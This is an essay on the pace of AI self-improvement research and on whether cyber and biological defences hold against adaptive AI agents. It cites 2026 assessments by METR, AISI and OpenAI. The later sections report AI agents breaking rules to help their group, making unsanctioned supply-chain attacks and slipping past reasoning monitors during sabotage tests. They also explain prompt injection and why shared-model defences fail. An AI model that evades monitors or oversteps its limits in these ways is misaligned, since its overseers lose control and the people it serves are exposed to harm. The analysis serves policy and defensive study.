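In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish methods, applications and adoption. A method is an invention, such as the large language model. An application is a product that uses the method, such as a translation service. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use the product, and it spreads through an economy only as fast as people change their habits, workplaces and rules.

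Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Building applications also takes time, because developers have to learn from how people use them. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every field, or even in every company. Privacy rules block access to some of the data. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

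Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about methods. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI doing AI research might speed up progress in methods without limit. They say their argument would still hold, because they expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment.

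They claimed that fast research matters much less than fast deployment, not that slow adoption holds back research in laboratories. This claim was easier to defend before the break-ins of summer 2026. If a model can do harm before its release, the speed of research matters directly.

### A company that is its own first customer

The AI Futures Project's point that AI companies are the most aggressive adopters is strongest for research, where most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak. A company that uses a new model to write training software already owns the software, employs the people who understand it, and needs no regulator's approval. A failed experiment wastes some computing time, whereas a failure in a hospital could kill a patient. Engineers can often score the result automatically and try again the same day.

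An AI company can start using a model soon after building it and before the public has access, so slow public adoption can't delay this use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, and staff were already using the most capable of them in their work by the time outsiders came to study the effect. The public had no access to any of the three.

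Some outside limits do affect laboratories. A company needs revenue or investors to pay for chips and electricity, and slow adoption could eventually reduce that revenue. Some skills may also require experience that a data centre can't supply, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in Asterisk.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes models that improve quickly from an economy that improves itself without human or physical constraints. Even excellent models take time to deploy. This is a good reply to anyone who expects better models to transform the whole economy within months, but it does little to address the narrower worry about what a very capable model could do inside the company that built it.

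### When research by AI speeds itself up

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A simple model shows why people can agree that AI will take over research but disagree completely about takeoff speed.

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and a system that is twice as capable does research twice as fast. Research also gets harder over time, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The number *r* measures how quickly it gets harder. It is the number of times software capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as capable. If *r* is 0.5, the total research has to quadruple before capability doubles once.

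To double capability, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI systems doing the research are now twice as fast, which halves the time. Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

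| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | About 15 months |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 90 months |

At *r* = 1, capability grows at a steady exponential rate. Below 1, AI keeps improving but each step takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. Above 1, progress accelerates. At *r* = 2, the model fits an infinite number of doublings into about 20 months. This is physically impossible, so some limit the model leaves out would have to slow progress. The model is useful for finding the threshold above which progress accelerates, but not for predicting how far the acceleration would go.

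Progress inside laboratories also depends on computing power for experiments. A researcher with a promising idea has to test it, and faster thinking doesn't supply more chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple formula that gives equal weight to research labour and computing power for experiments. Under this formula, if the supply of chips is fixed, doubling research output takes four times as much research labour.

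Adding Cotra's formula to the simple model means the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than above 1. A doubling of AI ability now speeds up research by only about 1.4 times, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. At *r* = 2, doublings stay at six months each instead of getting shorter. At *r* = 1, each takes about 41% longer than the last.

A company can run more experiments by buying more chips, and better software may reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But if faster progress depends on buying chips, it also depends on investors, chip factories and power stations, which AI research can't speed up nearly as easily. Some large experiments also take weeks, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them.

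### How strong the loop is

There is no agreed value for *r*, and published forecasts differ widely. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simple model, that would put today's loop far below *r* = 1. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

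An older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson allows for much more. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80% chance of it taking between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He also noted that the software feedback loop could weaken or keep accelerating. The 80% range includes both a transition slow enough for regulators to follow and one that would end before a legislature could pass a bill.

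Economists have started to study the question more systematically. In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. The paper uses a series of simple models of how AI could speed up AI research to examine whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Such models show which quantities matter, but the values have to come from AI companies, which hold the records of how much research they did and what it achieved.

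### What the companies reported

Two announcements in September 2026 suggested that AI was taking over a good deal of research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

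OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction. These tasks would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still save time, but people are doing some of the research.

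Anthropic's safety policy treats the speed-up as dangerous enough to require more precautions when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

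That finding has not held up well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). By then, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition.

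### METR's estimate of a doubling

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 key staff. It had access to test scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents.

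*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's main results. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

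METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began. As Rodriguez explains, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted.

METR also looked for obstacles that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more data. This part of the assessment is the most relevant to takeoff speed, but it is also among the hardest to check because Anthropic removed the analysis of the obstacles from the public version.

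The redactions are a serious weakness because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders mainly have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it doesn't strengthen the published evidence.

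Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the assessment came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned sale of shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, and he describes METR as having close ties to the industry. A company selling shares could benefit from a finding that its research is speeding up. But METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and computing credit, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had also sharply criticised Anthropic's previous risk report.

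### What the doubling might leave out

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in their original essay that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles what professionals are paid to do. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this was little evidence of whether it could practise law.

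*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a small study that Narayanan and Kapoor publicised, gives some evidence on messier work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one paper, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. In their headline, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that agents "can't yet" do open-ended AI research.

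The study directly tests whether agents can choose a good approach and judge the result, which a closed research loop would require. But two papers are a very small sample, and the agents used publicly available models, while staff at the company METR studied had stronger ones. The two findings are also compatible, because AI can double the pace of research by doing the engineering while people keep making the important decisions. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance, though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

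In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is only part of the computing a company uses. Anthropic's agents write code, design experiments and produce training data by running existing models, and every leading company has greatly expanded this kind of computing. If a company has to keep paying for far more of it to maintain the pace, the acceleration depends partly on spending and could stall if the money ran out.

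Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion from the same doubling. Researchers influence only part of AI progress, because training compute provides the rest, so to double overall progress they would need to find software improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Under her formula for experiments, that requires four to nine times as much research labour. After several months the easiest ideas are gone, so the figure today might be about ten. She concludes that AI has already sped up Anthropic's researchers enormously, and that simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

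Cotra's figure is close to estimates from Anthropic's staff. Those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The match gives only limited support to either figure, because Cotra's is very uncertain and the staff's comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had warned in May that a similar survey at Anthropic provided little evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

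Even if both figures are right, they support the sceptics as well as Cotra. A tenfold increase in research labour would have only doubled the pace of progress, because the need for experiments and the growing difficulty of the problems offset the rest of the gain. A doubling also doesn't show whether *r* is above the tipping point, since a company that suddenly gains a large supply of AI labour will speed up for a while at any value of *r*. The pace will double again if the loop is strong, but if it is weak, progress will later slow unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

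The evidence from Anthropic goes against the claim that slow public adoption keeps laboratory research slow. Hospitals and courts reorganised no faster in 2026, yet Anthropic's measured progress probably doubled. The evidence doesn't yet show that research can keep accelerating without outside help.

### Narayanan on delegation and the closed loop

Narayanan commented on Anthropic's 26% figure in a Substack note in September, before METR published its assessment. He argued that people were skipping several steps between a company handing tasks to AI and an intelligence explosion. A company can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate a task without automating the whole process, and automate a process without making faster progress.

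Narayanan's main evidence comes from software. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, but this has not caused the explosion of new software or put programmers out of work, as people had expected a year earlier. Teams release software moderately faster, but they have had trouble with code quality and burnout, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan thinks research will probably follow the same course as AI's share of the work approaches 100%.

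He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to know whether this will hurt AI companies. Output is easy to count but progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so a company could mistake a rise in output for progress.

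METR's estimate weakens the part of Narayanan's argument that separates automation from faster progress. If METR is right, at least one company has had both, on tasks that can be graded. Narayanan can still cite the production-progress paradox and reply that benchmark scores measure output rather than progress. But that reply becomes harder to defend if models keep producing results that experts value, such as the recent proofs in mathematics.

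Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, because people would still have to handle the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He welcomes this because it gives people regular opportunities to notice problems and step in, provided that companies also invest in helping them understand and control the systems.

He makes an exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems run the whole research process without people. He says this could break the balance between human and AI control. He considers this closed loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than compute thresholds such as the one in California's SB 53. He would also prefer it to rules that depend on superintelligence or a given level of harm.

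Narayanan's emphasis has changed. In 2025 he and Kapoor regarded how fast AI methods advanced as largely irrelevant. He still doubts that a closed loop would produce superintelligence, because he thinks the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. But he now considers something that could happen entirely inside an AI company, before any deployment, a good reason to regulate.

Ball takes a similar view to Narayanan's. He calls using AI as a tool to build better AI "weak recursion", and compares it to blacksmiths using iron tools to make more iron. In "strong recursion", the AI plans and builds its successor on its own. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion but almost none of strong recursion. He opposes banning weak recursion but supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI companies. Narayanan also quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement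 until it is safe.

The agreement does not cover the period just before the loop closes. Rodriguez points out that when each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to check that it is safe. Narayanan's bottleneck protects the public only if the people in it have time to do their job and their employer wants them to. As AI gets faster, those people will account for a growing share of the remaining delay, so a company in a race will have more incentive to remove them. Even if they stay, they could formally supervise every stage and still miss a problem that a slower process would have revealed.

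### Comparing the pace of law and AI

The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Critics often compare such delays with the growth of METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and closer to every three or four months since 2024.

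If the length of task a system can manage doubled every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold in 40 months. A system that could manage a one-hour task when the Commission proposed a law could manage one that takes about six months of full-time work when the law took effect. Legislators who wrote rules only after each new capability appeared would never catch up.

The contrast is even greater if progress accelerates. In the simple model, with *r* = 2 and a first doubling of four months, all later doublings together would take less than 14 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, but it could still go a long way before a legislature finished its work.

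The comparison overstates how much AI advanced while the EU was debating the act. At the older doubling time of seven months, AI would have doubled about six times, not ten. The recent growth rate may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when companies will already be spending a sizable share of their computing on reinforcement learning and can't keep raising that share so quickly.

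A thousandfold increase in time horizon does not make a system a thousand times more dangerous or useful. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined several sets of software and research tasks and measured difficulty by how long experts needed to complete them. A system that succeeds half the time on such tasks might still fail at a job that depends on unwritten knowledge or dealing with people.

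A law doesn't have to be rewritten every time AI improves. A duty to report break-ins applies equally to a weak model and a strong one. Legislators can also let an agency update the details, as New York did when it gave DIGIT the power to write further rules. Laws that depend on a technical number go out of date fastest. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that computing costs money, so developers always have an incentive to get the same results with less computing. A model could then become dangerous while staying below a compute threshold.

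The difference in pace is therefore a good argument for passing durable rules early, but a weaker one for stopping AI development, because it doesn't show that existing rules would fail. A rule triggered by a closed research loop might last longer than a compute threshold, since its meaning wouldn't change as training became cheaper.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The two sides make different predictions about the next year or two, and several measurements could show which is right.

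Repeating METR's assessment in 2027 would provide the most useful evidence. If AI's share of research keeps rising but progress stays at about twice the old rate, the limits that Narayanan and Naam describe are probably real. If progress reaches four times the old rate without a comparable increase in chips and staff, the feedback loop is probably strong enough to sustain itself. METR would have to count the computing used to run AI agents as well as to train models, or Ball's objection would still apply. It would also need data from OpenAI and Google, since one company could be unusual.

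As a second measurement, covering messy work, researchers could repeat Kirgis and colleagues' study every few months with many more questions, the best internal models, and judges who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote each paper. If expert approval rose as quickly as benchmark scores, it would be much harder to argue that the acceleration is limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

A company could also run an experiment on itself by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with its newest model and teams with last year's, then comparing how much each project improved the next model. This would replace the staff's guesses about their own productivity with a measured difference. The experiment would be expensive because some teams would have to work more slowly, but it would help the company decide how much to spend on AI agents.

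People outside the companies can count discoveries more easily than they can measure productivity. In August, METR published work by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, who searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. These records could reveal an acceleration that companies had not reported, but they omit any discoveries that companies keep secret.

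The best test of whether AI research is becoming a closed loop is how long it continues without a person making a decision that changes its course. The top level of Anthropic's index seems to mean full autonomy on a task, and its share was still zero in September. Narayanan notes that even this level would fall short of an AI building its own successor. A company could instead record who chose the research question, who approved the experiment, and who decided what to do with the result. A long period in which no person made any of these decisions would be a warning under either side's theory.

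METR has already seen data on training efficiency, headcount and the cost of running agents, which is most of what is needed to estimate *r* for Anthropic. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full assessment. The summaries that California receives under SB 53 would not be enough.

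## Can defences built for human attackers hold against adaptive AI agents?

If research inside AI companies can speed up while legislatures take years to respond, a lot depends on existing defences elsewhere. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the defences society needs against misuse "will also serve as protection against potential misalignment risks". If they are right, governments can strengthen hospitals and power grids without first settling how likely an AI system is to act against its owners.

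Defences built for human attackers most plausibly hold against AI agents when they block an action no matter who attempts it. A patched server resists a criminal's program and an escaped agent's program equally well. Defences that depend on what people want or who they are, such as the threat of prosecution or checks on new customers, less plausibly hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe harm. Refusing criminals' requests does not stop a model that attacks unprompted, so OpenAI added monitoring that can stop the model partway through a task.

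### What ordinary security assumes about an attacker

Security engineers usually plan for a bounded adversary, one with limited skill, money, time and willingness to take risks. They try to make an attack more trouble than it is worth, and rarely try to make it impossible. An adaptive adversary learns from each failure and changes its method. Good human attackers adapt too, but they are still bounded, and most defences rely on that. AI agents have only some of these limits.

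| Assumption | Why it usually holds for people | Does it hold for capable AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour is scarce | Experts take years to train | No, for many targets, because an operator can run thousands of copies |
| Punishment deters | People fear prison | No, although courts can still punish the agent's owner |
| Attempts are few | Each one takes an expert days | No, unless someone cuts the agent off |
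| Coordination leaves traces | Conspirators meet, talk and pay each other | Partly, if someone reads the traces in time |
| The attacker has no place inside the defender's tools | Companies vet their staff and suppliers | No, if the defender relies on the same model |

AI has quickly weakened the assumption about labour. In capture-the-flag exercises, an attacker must break into a system and retrieve a hidden code. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

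Attempts have also become cheap. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of one long run against a simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Comparing that with the price of a run overstates the models' advantage, because these four usually stall partway through.

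An agent has no money or freedom to lose, so its training has to restrain it the way fear of punishment restrains people. OpenAI reports some success with this. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and set up the surrounding security systems as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But in September AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had. A model's restraint apparently carries over from one setting to another less reliably than a person's fear of prison does.

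The assumption about coordination has held up best. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left an enormous written record, but nobody acted on it in time. Models also seem to be improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, the security company that also ran Anthropic's testing environment, Astra scored 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On exercises in evading detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%.

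OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less encouraging about monitors that read a model's reasoning. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which would be much harder to catch.

### The arithmetic of layered defence

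Defenders layer their protections so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. Suppose a bank has four protections: an email filter, a login check, a network monitor and a second approval for large payments. Each stops 90% of attempts, and they fail independently. The chance of getting through all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

If each independent attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, a gang that can manage ten attempts has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker that can make 1,000 has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000).

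Now suppose that the layers have a 5% chance of sharing a flaw that defeats them all, and that any attacker will find the flaw if it exists.

| Attempts and layers | Chance of a break-in, no shared flaw | Chance of a break-in, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt, four layers | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 attempts, four layers | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| 1,000 attempts, five layers | 1.0% | 5.9% |
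| 1,000 attempts, six layers | 0.1% | 5.1% |

For a single attempt, almost all the risk comes from the shared flaw. After about 500 attempts against four layers, repetition becomes the larger risk. The bank can reduce that risk by adding layers, but if they have the same flaw, the total risk can't fall below 5%. With six layers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the flaw, so a seventh wouldn't be worth the money.

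These figures assume that a failed attacker has to start over. An adaptive agent might keep what it has gained, such as a working password, and retry only the next layer. It would then need ten tries per layer on average, or 40 in all, instead of 10,000.

Detection helps the defender about as much. If the bank notices one failed attempt in 100, and permanently expels the attacker when it does, the attacker's chance of ever getting through four independent layers falls to about 1%, however many times it tries. But expelling an agent for good is hard, as OpenAI found in July.

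Real attempts are also less independent than the ones in the table. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, and would then count as far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts.

### One model in many defences

A model used by many defences is an obvious candidate for the shared flaw. If the bank uses the same model to filter email, check logins, read network logs and advise staff on payments, an attacker who finds wording that makes the model treat an attack as harmless could use that wording against every layer. This technique of hiding instructions in material the model will read is called prompt injection.

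OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks in its own tests, up from 96.23%. But if the failures were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would still have about an 88% chance of getting at least one past the model.

Misalignment adds a problem that human intruders don't pose. Many of the agents in the July attack broke rules because they thought it would help their group. If training produced that tendency, a copy of the same model working as a guard may have it too, and could let an intruder through without being tricked. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the attack's records, which was a mild version of this problem.

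Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s to warn that attackers could exploit a weakness in one AI model across every application that uses it. They make this point against nonproliferation, policy that limits how many actors can build or obtain powerful AI, because it would leave fewer models to choose from. The same reasoning applies to their advice that defenders adopt AI. If a country's hospitals, banks and grid operators all bought their protection from two or three AI companies, the country would itself have created the kind of shared weakness they warn about. Their preference for more competition and open models would help here, so their programme is consistent at least on this point.

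Defenders can also reduce the overlap deliberately. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of requests for help with biological weapons separately from the classifiers that check its conversations, "to decorrelate" the two. A bank could buy models from different developers, although models trained on similar data by similar methods may share weaknesses. Layers without AI are safer, because clever wording has no effect on an offline backup or on a payment limit that only two people with physical keys can raise.

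### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring a company network of about 20 machines to taking it over completely. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Results appear in AISI's April evaluation, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports results for the newest models.

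| Date of result | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never completed; 16 steps on average | Not completed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 2 of 10 runs | Not completed |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, later result | Completed in 3 of 10 runs | No completion reported |
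| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 runs | Completed in 3 of 10 runs |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly completed | No result reported |

Within weeks, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one under the same product name, though with ten runs each, luck could explain some of the difference. Models have also improved on AISI's shorter tasks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

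The ranges are considerably easier to attack than a well-run company network. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start. The network has no active defenders and lacks common defensive tools, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences. In one respect the tests are too hard, because AISI limited how much text models could process, and they were still making progress when they reached that limit.

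Tests on real software give a more worrying picture of what models can find. When OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened browser (one with extra protection), the model built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

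OpenAI and Irregular evidently mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI withheld the names and settings of the products it used to keep attackers from exploiting unpatched flaws, so outsiders can't compare the targets. The safest reading is that very strong defences still stopped the best released model in September 2026, but good ones often didn't.

### What happens when an AI defends the network

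AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) have already tried something similar in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They let an AI agent attack several simulated networks, first undefended and then with AI agents strengthening the machines and responding to the intruder. The attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% across the networks without defenders, and from zero to 55% with them.

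Much of the defenders' success depended on their access. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control of every machine and could change settings across the whole network at once, while the attacker had to find its way from one machine to the next. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none.

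A complex business network was harder to protect. The defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%. A smaller defending model noticed the intruder ten times sooner, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. Early detection didn't help because the defender couldn't make use of it, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI's staff in July.

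Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders will improve together because both draw on the same advances in AI. Their results give this some support, but the lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model. The team counted how many machines or hidden codes the attacker captured, but did not test whether an attacker could turn the defender's own agent against it. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the value of access but very little about the shared flaw.

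### The offence-defence balance after 2026

The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest historical evidence that it can favour defenders comes from automated bug-finding. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that fuzzers, and related tools that work through the possible paths a program can take, have for years been "superhuman" at finding flaws. Although anyone can download these tools, they became mainly defensive because defenders paid for most of their development and could run them with full access to their own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI similarly used frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems.

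The precedent gives good reason to doubt that superhuman bug-finding must be a disaster, but it covers only part of what an AI agent can do. A fuzzer typically reports that a program crashes on some input. A skilled person then has to work out how to exploit the crash and what to do once inside, and such people were scarce. Astra can find the flaw and write the exploit, and on AISI's ranges other models have carried out the rest of the attack.

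Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone installs the fix. A browser maker can send an update to most of its users in days, but a hospital may have to keep a scanner running on old software because the manufacturer no longer supports it, or because the hospital can't take the machine out of use for an afternoon. An attacker needs only one machine without the fix, so equal access to AI doesn't give attackers and defenders equal results.

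Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. They admit in the 2026 essay that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance". They consider existing industry efforts important but insufficient, and concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

This matters more than its cautious wording suggests, because their 2025 objection to restricting cyber capabilities was conditional. They argued that advances in bug-finding tend to favour defenders, and that restrictions would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". If it does change, that objection no longer holds by their own reasoning. Their other objections include that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and that open models are only months behind the leading closed ones. They think a delay of a few months is worth having mainly if defenders use it to make repairs.

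### Biological attacks still have physical steps

An AI agent can copy a computer exploit in seconds, but it would need a laboratory to copy a pathogen. To get past the physical obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on, it would have to recruit people or order from companies, and either would give someone a chance to notice the attempt.

Expert knowledge is no longer much of a barrier. People with doctorates or similar experience score 38% on AISI's biology questions, and AISI reported in December 2025 that frontier models had far surpassed them. It added that knowledge alone fell far short of the help a PhD researcher could give in a laboratory, though models had made considerable progress on planning and troubleshooting experiments.

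Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the most promising defences at the physical stage. Suppliers can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms before making it. The check works the same way whether a terrorist or an AI agent placed the order, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim well. But a capable agent may get past it with a newly designed sequence that doesn't resemble any known dangerous one. Checks on the customer's identity can also fail, since an agent in AISI's July tests invented several people to win a stranger's trust.

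Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay calls for better screening but gives no figures on how many suppliers already screen their orders. Without them, there is good reason to think this defence could work but little evidence that it is working.

Controls on biological AI tools may not last long by themselves. On 26 October 2026, AISI published a test of open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that the method was effective and selective, but might not hold up if someone trains the model further. The same day, AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological tools from a scientific paper. If they can do so reliably, limiting access to the original tools will achieve less, and security will depend more on the physical checks.

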